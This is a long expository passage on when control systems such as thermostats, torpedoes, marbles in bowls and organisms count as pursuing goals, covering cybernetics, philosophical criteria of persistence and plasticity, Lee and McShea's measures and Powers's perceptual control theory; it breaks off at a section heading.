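# When a Control System Counts as Pursuing a Goal: Behavioural and Internal Criteria

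## Control systems and the question of their goals

A control system acts on a variable to bring it to, or keep it near, some value. A thermostat and furnace control the temperature of a house, an autopilot controls the heading of a ship, and the human body keeps its core temperature close to 37 °C in hot and cold weather. According to Bechhoefer's *Control Theory for Physicists*, Ktesibios, a Greek working in Alexandria in the third century BC, seems to have steadied his water clocks with a float valve like the one in a modern flush toilet. A general theory arrived only in the twentieth century. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener extended it from machines to animals and societies in a book that gave the field the name cybernetics.

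People describe control systems in the language of purpose almost without noticing, saying that the heating came on to warm the house or that the autopilot is trying to hold its course. Whether this language is ever literally true of a machine or a simple animal is an old dispute, complicated partly by different uses of the term "goal-directed". According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), the biologists and philosophers who debated the question in the mid-twentieth century would have counted an insect's flight towards light as goal-directed. Researchers on animal cognition reserve the term for behaviour that stems from a mental representation of a goal, and they use the insect as a contrast.

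Control systems came into the dispute because they seemed to explain how a goal can guide present action, even though it lies in the future and a future event cannot cause a present one. As Gary Cziko explains in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a control system already contains something that stands for the goal state. It compares this with present conditions, and its actions reduce the difference until little of it remains.

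### The parts of a feedback loop

In a house with electric heating, a thermometer in the hall is the sensor. The reference value, or set point, is the temperature the occupant has chosen, say 20 °C. A comparator subtracts the sensed temperature from the reference value to produce the error signal, which drives the effector, here the heater. Everything else that changes the temperature, such as the weather or an open window, is a disturbance. As the heater warms the air, the thermometer reading rises, the error shrinks and the heater eases off, which closes the loop. Engineers call this negative feedback because the error drives action that reduces it.

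A little algebra shows how well it works. Let *y* be the temperature at which the house settles, *r* the reference value, and *d* the temperature the house would have without heating. Suppose that the heater adds *K* degrees for every degree of error; *K* is the gain. Then

*y* = *d* + *K*(*r* − *y*),

and collecting the terms in *y* gives

*y* = (*Kr* + *d*) / (1 + *K*).

This is the simplest case of a formula that Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, derives for feedback loops in general. With *r* = 20 and *K* = 9, a house that would sit at 5 °C without heating settles at (180 + 5)/10 = 18.5 °C. If *d* drops to −5 °C, the house settles at 17.5 °C. The loop divides the disturbance by 1 + *K*, so a 10-degree drop in *d* lowers the indoor temperature by 1 degree.

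Under this rule the house can never reach 20 °C, because the heater gives heat only while some error remains. At 18.5 °C the error is 1.5 degrees, and nine times 1.5 is the 13.5 degrees needed to raise the house from 5 °C. A higher gain narrows the gap (with *K* = 99 the two temperatures are 19.85 and 19.75 °C). Engineers can close it with integral action, in which the controller adds up the error over time, so that a small but lasting shortfall gradually increases the heat. Astrom (2006) gives the example of a car on cruise control, which slows a little at the foot of a hill and then gradually returns to its set speed.

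Real thermostats differ from the formula in two ways. The familiar kind only switches the heating on or off. A good one also anticipates a little, as Astrom notes, cutting the heat before the temperature reaches the set point. Because heaters and sensors lag, the temperature would otherwise swing back and forth across the set point.

Two properties of the loop matter when attributing a goal to it. First, it need not sense the disturbance. Cziko's example is again cruise control, which cannot detect a headwind, a trailer or a fouled spark plug but still holds the car's speed, because all of them affect speed, the one thing it measures. Second, the loop controls the reading, and controls the world only so far as the reading is right. If the hall thermometer reads 1 degree too high, the house in the example settles 0.9 degrees lower. With a candle under the thermometer, the house may freeze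 while the error signal stays near zero. An observer who wants to name the goal state then has to choose between the temperature of the house and the thermometer reading, which nobody needs to distinguish while the equipment works.

Not every feedback loop contains a reference value. Melting glaciers expose darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. This is positive feedback, which amplifies a change, and it has no set point. *Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of Bechhoefer's book, describes the feedback loop itself as a "theoretical construct imposed on a system". The construct fits where an observer can pick out two parts that make sense in isolation, and where one part affects the other before the other responds. The parts are easy to pick out when they are separate boxes connected by wires. They are harder to pick out in a steam engine, where the speed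 governor is made of rods and wheels like the rest of the machine, and finding the loops in a living cell is a research topic of its own.

### Feedforward control and moving targets

Another control technique is feedforward, in which the controller acts on a prediction, made by itself or its designer, without measuring the result. Suppose an installer calculates that the unheated house would be at 5 °C and sets the heater to add 15 degrees. The house then settles at exactly 20 °C, closer to the target than it got with the feedback loop. If colder weather lowers *d* to −5, the heater still adds 15 degrees and the house settles at 10 °C.

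An outdoor thermometer would let the heater respond to cold weather before it got cold indoors, but it would not detect an open window or a heater weakened by age. In *Feedback control systems*, Boyd gives a similar example of an electric heater that has to bring a metal plate to 150 °F. The feedforward controller assumes that each watt raises the plate by 1 °F. If the true figure is 0.9, the plate ends up 8 °F too cold. Feeding back the error with a gain of 10 cuts the shortfall to about 1 °F. Feedback is useful because of this kind of uncertainty, and engineers usually combine the two methods, using feedforward for the changes they can foresee and feedback for the rest.

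A definition of goal pursuit that requires feedback excludes some systems that do control their variable, at least while conditions stay as expected. It also relies on a distinction that an observer may be unable to see. On a day that matches the installer's assumptions, a house with a heater on fixed settings and a house with a good feedback loop both stay near 20 °C. An observer can tell them apart by temperature only when a disturbance occurs.

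Control engineers also distinguish regulation, which holds a variable at a constant value, from tracking, which makes it follow a value that changes over time. The heated house is a case of regulation. Mechanisms that steer a gun or missile towards a moving target are cases of tracking, and they look far more purposeful. Yet the difference depends partly on which variable the observer picks. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes Romeo's pursuit of Juliet as control of a single quantity, the distance between them, with "close" as its reference value. On this description Romeo is regulating, and Juliet's movements are a disturbance, as the weather is for the heated house. An observer who measured his position on a map instead would describe him as tracking.

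### Goal, function and designer's purpose

A thermostat's goal state, if it has one, is the condition that its behaviour is directed at, such as 20 °C in the hall. Its designer's purpose is whatever the people who made it wanted from it, perhaps comfort or lower fuel bills. The two can differ completely. If an electrician reverses the wiring, so that the heater runs when the house is too warm and stops when it is too cold, the designer's purpose is unchanged, but the behaviour now drives the temperature away from 20 °C.

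Having a biological function also differs from having a goal. On the standard account, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Many things have functions but no goals. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Engineers speak of the functions of parts in a similar way. In *Teleology*, Tugby suggests that a thermostat is arguably a goal-directed system, but gives its bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, only the function of gauging temperature. Goals and functions also differ in what they belong to. The goal of a swallow's migration is also the swallow's goal in flying south, whereas the function of a trait often does not carry over to the whole animal.

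The goal and function of a behaviour usually coincide, but the philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that they are distinct. Attracting mates may be both the goal and the function of a bird's dance, so the two claims sound the same. Wright's example of the difference was freshwater plankton, which change their depth during the day. According to Wright, the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around the animal roughly constant, as experiments with artificial lamps can establish. Its function is to keep the oxygen supply constant, which it does because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

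Okasha accepts the distinction but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue for the movement, but oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that plankton sink by day to avoid predators that hunt by sight. This fits *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche*, which describes marine plankton that commonly stay below the depth at which light reaches a threshold, and that adjust quickly even when a cloud passes. A lamp can therefore move the plankton even if their predators stay where they are, which is enough for Wright's argument to separate what the behaviour responds to from what it is good for.

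His description of the goal is less well supported. *Daphnia*, the water flea, is drawn to visible light, and *Size-structured risk assessments govern Daphnia migration* reports that it stays in the bright surface water, where its food is most plentiful, unless predators or ultraviolet radiation threaten it. An animal that behaves this way is not simply holding the light constant. The lamp experiment identifies a cue, but inferring a goal from that cue requires some criterion of goal pursuit.

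Okasha also disagrees with part of Wright's conclusion. Wright held that a behaviour's function could be a later consequence of its goal as well as something correlated with it. But if a behaviour brings about a goal state, and that state brings about a benefit, then reaching the goal state also raises fitness. Calling only the final benefit "the function" is then partly a matter of convention. Goal and function are clearly separate when the goal state and the benefit are merely correlated, as dim water and safety are.

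### Three criteria and two kinds of degree

Three criteria for saying that a system pursues a goal recur in attempts to rank systems. The first, coordinated tracking, is behavioural. The system's movements must stay matched to an object as the object's position changes. Behavioural criteria of this kind go back to a classification that Wiener published with Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow in 1943. The second criterion is stricter and requires an internal error signal or reward signal. A reward signal indicates how good a result was, but not which action would have been better. The third and most demanding criterion is trial-and-error selection, in which the system tries varied strategies and keeps those whose results score better.

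A system can meet one criterion but not another. A telescope on a clockwork mount follows a star across the sky all night, so its motion is coordinated with the star's, but it has no sensor pointed at the star and therefore no error signal. The heater in the example has an error signal but does not follow a moving object, and its rule never changes. A heater that tried a different gain each week and kept the one that held the temperature best would be selecting by trial and error.

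Many writers add that goal pursuit comes in degrees. The degrees can be an ordered series of capacities, each of which a system either has or lacks, or they can be amounts of a single quantity. Giving the heater a way to learn its own gain adds a capacity. Raising the gain from 9 to 99 only changes a quantity, since the loop then cuts a disturbance to a hundredth of its size instead of a tenth.

The two readings can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. A thermostat with a high gain may hold its variable far more tightly than a clumsy learner that ranks above it on the ladder. Anyone who proposes a ladder must also justify the order of its rungs. An animal that learns by trial and error which of two levers produces a reward does not need to track a moving object, so it is not obvious that the more demanding capacity includes the less demanding one.

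Even a difference in capacity may have no sharp boundary. In *Historical Introduction*, Bechhoefer defines complex controllers as those that could run any algorithm and simple controllers as all the others, but allows that a series of machines might lead from one kind to the other with no obvious place to draw the line. The distinction may still be meaningful. Okasha holds, in discussing animal minds, that borderline cases are compatible with clear cases on either side.

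### The test cases

Six systems serve as test cases for the criteria.

- A marble in a bowl rolls down from wherever someone releases it and comes to rest at the bottom.
- A mechanical clock turns its hands at a steady rate, with a spring or a falling weight for power and an internal mechanism that evens out the motion.
- A thermostat switches a heater on and off and so keeps a room near the set temperature.
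- A homing torpedo picks up sound from a ship and steers towards it as the ship moves.
- A lever-pressing rat has learned that pressing a lever brings food, and an experimenter can then spoil the food or change what the lever does.
- A language-model agent is a program in which a neural network trained on text receives a task in words, takes actions such as running code or searching the web, and reads the results before it chooses the next action.

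## Goal-directedness as a pattern of behaviour

The most direct way to find out whether a system pursues a goal is to watch what it does when circumstances change. Suppose a car follows a man along a road, turning whenever he turns, in order to run him down. In a 1950 passage quoted at the start of *The Engineering of Purpose*, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls steered it instead of a human driver. Either way, the man has the same reason to jump aside and the same grounds for expecting the car to swerve after him.

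Treating goal-directedness as a pattern of behaviour lets an observer test a guess about a system's goal state by changing the conditions and checking whether the system changes its behaviour so as to reach the same state. The test works on a machine, an amoeba or a person, without anyone first deciding which of them have minds. Tugby points out that this approach also avoids circularity. If the function of a part is what it contributes to the goal of the whole, a biologist needs a way to identify the goal without already knowing what the parts are for.

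### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) first set out this approach systematically in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They counted any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and studied only how the thing's output relates to its input, deliberately ignoring its internal structure. They then divided behaviour in two, divided one of the halves again, and so on.

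The first division separates active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy of its output, from passive behaviour, in which it does not. A thrown stone is passive because the thrower supplied all its energy. A soaring bird is also passive, because the energy it uses remains outside it, in the air. Only active behaviour is divided further, so the scheme cannot class a soaring bird as purposeful, even when it is returning to its nest. Yet the source of a system's energy seems to have little to do with whether the system is pursuing a goal.

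"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", by Rosenblueth and colleagues, divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, defined as a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed to any particular final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works. By contrast, the paper classes a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as intrinsically purposeful.

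Purposeful behaviour divides according to whether signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog without feedback, because the strike is so fast that a nerve impulse would probably not have time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before it was over. Continuous feedback works better when the goal moves, but it can fail through overcorrection. A machine that steers towards a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot by more each time until it misses. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares this to the behaviour of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. They show no obvious disorder at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more until the water spills.

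Behaviour with feedback may also be predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. Prediction needs information about time as well as space, so a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can learn only distance from scent. Predictions also differ in order. The cat's is first-order because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both target and stone, and slings and bows require still higher orders. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that part of the gap between humans and other mammals may lie in how high an order each can manage.

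"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" arranges types of behaviour in what looks like a hierarchy, but it does not defend the order of the levels. It concedes that each division arbitrarily singles out one interesting feature, that its criteria are of different kinds, and that many other classifications were available.

### Correlation and feedback

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives two accounts of purpose. It defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that leads to a definite correlation with something else. On the next page, it states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. Yet its classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback.

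One can partly reconcile these statements by counting what the snake saw before it struck as a signal from the goal, although this signal does not correct anything during the strike. That does not work for another of the paper's examples, a machine set to hit a shining object even though it is insensitive to light. The machine never receives any signal from the object, but whoever aimed it did.

Neither account implies the other. The clockwork telescope stays correlated with its star without any feedback, while a torpedo chasing a faster ship uses feedback to correct its course throughout but never reaches it. The accounts also require different evidence, because an observer can see a correlation but has to infer feedback from how the system responds to disturbances. Later readers have accordingly classified the paper differently. Tugby treats it as behaviouristic, while Lee and McShea (2020),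 in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, list it among the first attempts to identify goal-directed behaviour by its internal mechanism.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

*Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, by the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), attacked the definitions. Taylor noted that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a perfectly static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also noted that the paper he was criticising uses the word "correlation" only once and never defines it. Ordinarily, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, which is true of almost any two things. In a stricter sense, they are correlated if they regularly go together, and Taylor's examples of this included the hands of a clock. But the clock was supposed to be a case without purpose. Requiring a final condition does not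 clearly exclude it either, since a clock that nobody winds will eventually stop with its hands in a definite position relative to the numerals.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. As Tugby reports, they held that purposefulness comes in degrees and that observers can test for it by varying the conditions. They also denied that a machine's goal is whatever its designer intended, since a complex weapon might pursue targets that nobody meant it to attack. That possibility is a good reason to look at behaviour. But they also counted some very simple devices as goal-directed, including a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. In 1943 they had used an ordinary roulette wheel as their model of purposelessness. It is also hard to see how a compass needle would have passed their first division, since the earth's magnetic field supplies the force that turns it.

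Taylor granted in his rejoinder that the reply had removed some of the difficulties. He still doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes, because any state the process happens to produce can be called its goal. He offered his own account in terms of belief and desire, either of which may be unconscious. He also pointed out that a system may never reach its goal, which is a problem for any theory based on successful behaviour.

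Taylor was right about the word "correlation", since a marble at rest in a bowl and a marble glued to the rim both have a definite spatial relation to the bowl. The reply points to a better criterion, which is whether a system would still have reached its end under different conditions. Varying the conditions tests this. Several writers built their definitions on that idea.

### Persistence and plasticity

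Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) introduced directive correlation, which a homing torpedo illustrates. The target ship's heading affects where the ship will be a minute later and, through the sound that reaches the torpedo, where the torpedo will be. These two positions are directively correlated if, for each of a range of headings the ship might have taken, the torpedo would have gone where it needed to go for a hit. A clockwork telescope tracking a star fails this test because it would have turned in exactly the same way even if the star had moved differently.

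In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite made plasticity the mark of goal-directed behaviour, meaning that the system can reach the same goal state under a variety of circumstances. According to Tugby, these circumstances include different environments, not just different starting positions in one environment. A rat that can find food from any corner of one maze, but not in any other maze, would show little plasticity.

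Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, gave the most formal account, which combined plasticity with persistence. He described a system *S* by variables for the states of its parts, and supposed that *S* is in a goal state *G*. He defined a primary variation as a change in one variable that would take *S* out of *G* if the others stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards *G* if the other parts then change so as to keep *S* in *G* or bring it back. The goal state must also be distinctive of the system, not just a condition it happens to be in.

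Nagel's favourite example was the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine in 1788. Two metal balls hang on arms from a spinning shaft. If the engine speeds up, perhaps because its load has become lighter, the balls fly outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The change in speed is the primary variation, and the movement of the arms and valve compensates for it. Like Braithwaite, Nagel held that directive organization is a matter of degree, increasing with the range of primary variations for which the system can compensate. He did not say how many variations a system must be able to compensate for.

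The biologist Daniel McShea argues that something outside the system makes persistence and plasticity possible. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) describe a goal-directed entity as a small thing moving inside a large "field" that guides it. For example, the sound spreading out from a ship guides a torpedo. The sound is present wherever the torpedo strays, so it can redirect the torpedo after a deviation, and it surrounds the ship, so the torpedo can start from many places. Similarly, a dung beetle rolling its ball away from rivals at the dung pile uses the Milky Way as a reference to keep a straight line over rough ground.

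The beetle's path keeps a constant relation to the galaxy, but the beetle is trying to get away from the dung pile, so correlation with an object is a poor guide to the goal. The theory also explains something that looking inside the torpedo would not, since no mechanism could find the ship without the sound. But a floating log in the same water receives the same sound and does not move toward the ship. The field alone cannot explain this difference, and McShea and Babcock accept that internal mechanisms are part of the explanation.

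Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) brought a similar idea into writing on AI. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. For a heated house, the target set might be every state in which the hall is between 19 and 21 °C, and the basin might include every starting temperature from freezing to 35 °C. The wide basin corresponds to plasticity, and the resistance to perturbation corresponds to persistence. The definition applies to the whole system, so it does not require identifying which part does the optimizing.

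### Measuring the two properties

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it should be measurable. Lee and McShea devised separate measures of persistence and plasticity and tried both on bacteria and a person.

They treat persistence as a bias towards the goal. If *G* now stands for the number of moves that take the system closer to its goal, *N* for the total number of moves, and *R* for the proportion of moves towards the goal that a randomly moving thing would make in the same place, then persistence is

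*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*).

A random walker scores 0 on average, and a system that always moves closer scores 1. The correction for *R* matters because walls and corners limit the available moves, so a system at the edge of a dish tends to move inwards whether or not it is looking for the food in the middle.

Plasticity compares the length of the path with the distance from the start to the goal. The researchers plot the median path length against the starting distance, fit a straight line, and take

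*Q* = 1/*S*,

where *S* is the slope. A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. One whose path grows by three metres for every extra metre of starting distance has a slope of 3 and a plasticity of about 0.33.

The bacteria were *E. coli* in a narrow channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. *E. coli* swims straight for a while and then tumbles into a random new direction, but it swims for longer between tumbles when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea used recordings of the bacteria's positions at half-second intervals. In a typical stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves, or 52.3 per cent, went up the gradient. Chance alone would give 50 per cent, so persistence was about 0.045, and it was close to 0.04 along most of the channel. Plasticity was much higher, at 0.71 for bacteria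 reaching one arbitrarily chosen finishing line and 0.50 for those reaching a line at a higher concentration.

The human subject moved one finger along the lines of a grid on a metal plate, trying to find a heat source hidden underneath. Over 40 runs, the subject first felt the heat at an average of 3.9 grid units (about 10 centimetres) from the source. Between three and four units away, 85 of 120 moves (71 per cent) went closer to the source, compared with 44 per cent expected by chance, so persistence was 0.48. Persistence was generally lower farther out. Plasticity was only 0.18, because paths became nearly six units longer for every extra unit of starting distance.

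These results show that the same formulas can measure both properties in very different organisms, but the scores need careful interpretation. Persistence was still 0.25 at seven to eight units from the source, where the subject could usually feel nothing. Lee and McShea attribute such scores largely to the subject's avoiding the visible edges of the plate and searching new ground. The persistence score therefore reflects any bias that leads towards the goal, whatever its cause. Even a perfect searcher could score less than 1 for plasticity, because the subject could move only along grid lines but the starting distance was measured in a straight line. For example, a source three units across and four units up is five units away but takes at least seven moves to reach. For the bacteria, the calculation left out those that did not reach the finishing line during the recording.

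Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria showed low persistence and high plasticity, while the person showed the reverse. This contrast is weak support, because they also warn that scores from such different set-ups cannot be meaningfully compared. Their thought experiment supports the conclusion better. In it, one person keeps a goal constantly in mind but approaches it in tiny zigzags, nearly all of which bring him slightly closer. Another mostly drifts at random, with occasional bursts straight towards the goal. The first has high persistence and low plasticity, and the second has the opposite.

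Lee and McShea's measures apply to systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and whoever uses them has to know where the goal is. The measures cannot show whether a system has a goal, and Lee and McShea did not design them to do so.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from many starting points and returns there if someone flicks it up the side, so it appears to have both plasticity and persistence. It also fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system, with the marble at rest at the bottom as the target set and the inside of the bowl as the basin of attraction. Yet few people would say that it is pursuing anything. Taylor had made a similar point with a pendulum that swings back to its lowest position after a gust of wind, and Nagel took both examples seriously.

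Lee and McShea's measures do not remove the difficulty. A marble in a smooth, dry bowl overshoots the bottom and spends almost half its time moving away from it, so its persistence would be close to 0. In a bowl of syrup, the marble creeps straight down from wherever it starts. Every move takes it closer to the bottom, and its path is as short as possible. Nobody would suppose that the syrup gives the marble a purpose, but the marble now scores 1, the maximum, on both measures, far above the bacteria and the person.

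Nagel's solution was to require that the variables that interact to maintain the goal state be independent of one another. He meant that no law of nature ties their values together apart from the way the system is connected. They still affect each other in the working system, since otherwise none could compensate for changes in another. When Watt's governor is disconnected from the engine, for example, any engine speed can occur with any position of the arms. The marble's relevant variables are its displacement from the bottom and the force pushing it back. As Tugby explains the argument, the laws of motion fix both, so they are not independent, and the marble does not count as goal-directed.

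This gives the verdict that most people want, but it depends on how the system is divided into parts. The laws of motion alone do not connect a marble's position with a force towards the centre, since a marble on a flat table can sit anywhere without being pushed back. The curve of the bowl connects the two, much as rods and joints connect the governor to the engine. A critic can ask why Nagel may disconnect the governor if nobody may flatten the bowl. The natural answer is that the governor is a separate part with states of its own, whereas the force on the marble is not a state of a second part. But this answer makes the distinction depend on the parts being separate, and Bechhoefer found the parts of the feedback loop hard to pick out in the steam engine.

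The condition also gives up the idea of judging by behaviour alone. Near the bottom of a shallow bowl, the force on the marble is proportional to its displacement *x*:

*F* = −*kx*,

where *k* depends on the marble's weight and the curve of the bowl. Now imagine a cart on a level track, with a sensor that measures its distance from the midpoint and a motor that pushes it back with exactly the same force. If its mass and friction suitably match the marble's, the cart will make the same movements after the same push. It satisfies Nagel's condition, because anyone can unplug the sensor and let the motor's force vary independently of the cart's position. The marble does not satisfy it. An observer who sees only the two sets of movements has no way of telling which of them has a goal.

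Other ways of excluding the marble also depend on what is inside the system, so an observer has to open it up, or at least disconnect something, to apply them. The biologist Ernst Mayr called behaviour "teleonomic" if an internal program guides it and "teleomatic" if it results from natural laws alone, as he thought the marble's did. Some philosophers require a negative feedback mechanism, with a sensor whose reading controls the output. Tugby regards this as one way of meeting Nagel's condition, since it is hard to think of a feedback mechanism whose controlling variables are not independent.

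Tugby suggests that defenders of the behavioural view could instead accept that the marble is goal-directed, but to a lesser degree than a homing missile, and cites McShea and Babcock as writers who take this view. Judging by their compass example, Rosenblueth and Wiener would probably have agreed. The marble returns only from places inside the bowl, whereas a missile copes with a much wider range of changes.

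Counting the marble as goal-directed is consistent, but it makes the choice of scale important. On a scale of reliability or directness, the marble in syrup ranks at the top. It ranks low only on something like Nagel's scale, which measures the range of changes a system can compensate for, and that range is hard to compare between systems. The marble can reach the bottom of the bowl from endlessly many starting positions, and it even follows a moving target if someone slides the bowl gently across the table. The missile fails outside the range of its sensors, just as the marble fails outside the bowl.

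A better test is to block the direct route. A marble rolling gently down the side of the bowl stops at a matchstick glued across its path, because going around it would require moving sideways or uphill first. The person searching for the heat source could easily go around such an obstacle. A bacterium might do so by luck, since it regularly tumbles into a new direction even when it is on course. A torpedo that can only steer towards the loudest sound is the standard example of a purposeful machine, but it does no better than the marble. It would run into a sandbank between it and the ship and stay there.

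## Goal-directedness as correction by an internal signal

A house whose heater is too weak may stay at 12 °C all winter with its thermostat set to 20 °C. You can read the setting off the dial, but you couldn't work it out from the temperature record because the house never gets that warm. Okasha gives a biological example of the same difficulty, a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up. An account that puts the goal inside the system can handle both cases, because a reference value exists whether or not the system ever reaches it.

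### Perceptual control theory

The best-known account of this kind is William Powers's perceptual control theory, which applies control engineering to psychology. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) identified an organism's purpose with the internal signal that carries the reference value. He blamed a diagram in Wiener's 1948 book for misleading psychologists about this. In the diagram, an arrow labelled "input" carries the reference value into the comparator from outside, but readers took it for a stimulus. The reference value comes from outside only because engineers build machines for people to set. In an organism, Powers argued, internal processes set it, and sensory signals enter the loop at another point.

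He also rejected the complaint that control theory treats people as machines. Engineers designed self-correcting machines to take over tasks that only humans and other animals had been able to do, such as holding a meter reading at a chosen value, so the machines were imitations of the organism.

The theory's central claim is that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. In the heated house with a gain of 9, the heater adds 13.5 degrees when the unheated temperature is 5 °C and 22.5 degrees when it is −5 °C. This 9-degree change in output limits the change in the thermometer reading to 1 degree. Any effect of the output that does not affect the sensor is a side effect, however much it matters to an onlooker.

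In Powers's (1990) computer demonstration *DEMO1*, a person moves a handle to keep a cursor between two marks while the program pushes the cursor up and down with a hidden disturbance. The cursor's position is the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance. Over a run of 900 data points, the correlation between handle and cursor is typically 0.2 or less, while that between handle and disturbance is about −0.95. A psychologist looking for the stimulus behind the hand movements would probably dismiss the cursor as irrelevant, even though the person can see only the cursor.

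The result makes sense if the hand works like a controller with integral action. Its position then depends on all the errors so far, so the present error alone is a poor predictor of it.

Powers arranged control systems in a hierarchy, in which a higher loop acts by setting the reference values of lower ones. Suppose the occupant of the house wants the hall at 20 °C and finds it at 18.5 °C. She has to turn the dial up to about 21.7 °C to bring the hall to 20 °C, and to 22.8 °C when the unheated temperature drops to −5 °C. Her own reference value stays at 20 °C while she changes the thermostat's. The theory similarly describes a driver whose goal of keeping a safe distance sets a target speed, which in turn sets how far to press the pedal. Each loop in such a system has its own goal, so a question about the system's goal can be answered only if it specifies the loop.

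### The test for the controlled variable

An observer cannot see an animal's reference values and has to infer them. Powers explains the reasoning with a tree whose branches stay still in a wind. Someone who knows the wind speed and how wind normally moves branches can conclude that something is holding them, perhaps hidden wires. His test for a controlled variable turns this reasoning into a procedure, which goes as follows for the heated house.

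1. Guess which variable the system controls, here the temperature of the hall.
2. Work out what a disturbance would do to that variable if nothing opposed it. If the weather lowers the unheated temperature from 5 to −5 °C, the hall should become 10 degrees colder.
3. Apply the disturbance, or wait for it, and measure. The hall goes from 18.5 to 17.5 °C, a change of 1 degree.
4. Compare the two figures. A change of nearly 10 degrees would have counted against the guess. A change of 1 degree means that something cancelled nine-tenths of the disturbance.
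5. Find out what opposed it. The heater is now adding 22.5 degrees instead of 13.5, and the extra 9 degrees account for the whole difference.
6. Find the sensor and block it. If the thermometer sticks at 18.5 °C, the heater goes on adding 13.5 degrees and the hall falls to 8.5 °C, the full 10 degrees.

The observer can then estimate the reference value as the temperature at which the heater stops adding heat. This gives 20 °C, although the hall has been at 18.5 °C and 17.5 °C.

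The test can also show whether the system controls the temperature of the hall or the thermometer reading. Suppose that a candle under the thermometer adds 10 degrees to the reading without warming the hall. If the system controlled neither, the reading would rise by 10 degrees and the hall would stay as it was. Instead, the heater cuts back until the reading settles at 19.5 °C, only 1 degree higher than before, while the hall cools by 9 degrees to 9.5 °C. By this test, the system controls the reading rather than the temperature of the hall.

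Powers's theory implies that a thermostat's goal is a state of its own thermometer, and that every goal an animal has is a state of its perceptions. This is harder to accept for people. Someone who wants a warm house would not feel that she had achieved it by fooling the thermometer. Powers could reply that the perception she controls is the cold she feels on her skin. That reply works for warmth, but it works less well for someone who wants her children to be safe after her death, because she will never perceive their safety then.

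The test also needs a good estimate of what would happen without control. Thick stone walls slow the cooling of a house, and an observer who ignored them might attribute their effect to the heating. The marble in the bowl raises the same problem. A steady sideways push moves it only a little way up the side, whereas on a flat table it would roll off, so it passes the first four steps. Only the last two steps, which examine the mechanism, exclude it, because it has no sensor to block.

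### From evolved programs to internal representations

Mayr's account of goal-directedness is also based on what is inside the system, but does not require the system to sense what it controls. As Okasha explains, Mayr thought that a goal-directed process has an endpoint, which brings the process to a stop. Meiosis, for example, ends in cells with a single set of chromosomes. The process also has an evolved program, mainly genetic instructions, that encodes the endpoint. Because the program exists before the process begins, the endpoint does not have to cause the events that lead to it.

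Mayr distinguished closed programs, which are fixed, from open ones, which experience can modify, and thought that open programs underlie most complex animal behaviour. He rejected the feedback account of goal-directedness, arguing that feedback helps a process reach its endpoint more precisely, but that the programmed mechanism that starts the process is what makes it goal-directed.

Nagel objected that the program view counts too many processes as goal-directed. The knee reflex follows a program, but few people would say that it pursues a goal. He also thought that Mayr's exclusion of automatic processes, if applied consistently, would rule out the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to count as goal-directed. His main objection was that nobody can observe the program. People judge whether a process is goal-directed by watching it, so in his view they must be relying on something other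 than the program.

Okasha finds this last objection weak because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. People could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemical composition. But he still rejects the program, because genes often become active only in response to conditions in and around the organism, which does not fit the idea of a fixed set of instructions that starts and directs everything.

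Okasha suggests replacing the program with an inner state that represents the goal state and helps to bring it about. The representation need not be conscious, since cognitive scientists already explain much of perception and movement by representations that people are unaware of. The proposal explains why deliberate human action belongs with other goal-directed behaviour, even though people are often erratic and give up easily. The inner state can guide behaviour through a comparison of the represented state with the actual one, but Okasha does not require this.

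The proposal probably does not cover everything that Mayr wanted to include. A tadpole reliably becomes a frog, but it is controversial whether its genes represent the frog. If they do not, development is not goal-directed on this account, however well it withstands interference.

### Error signals and reward signals

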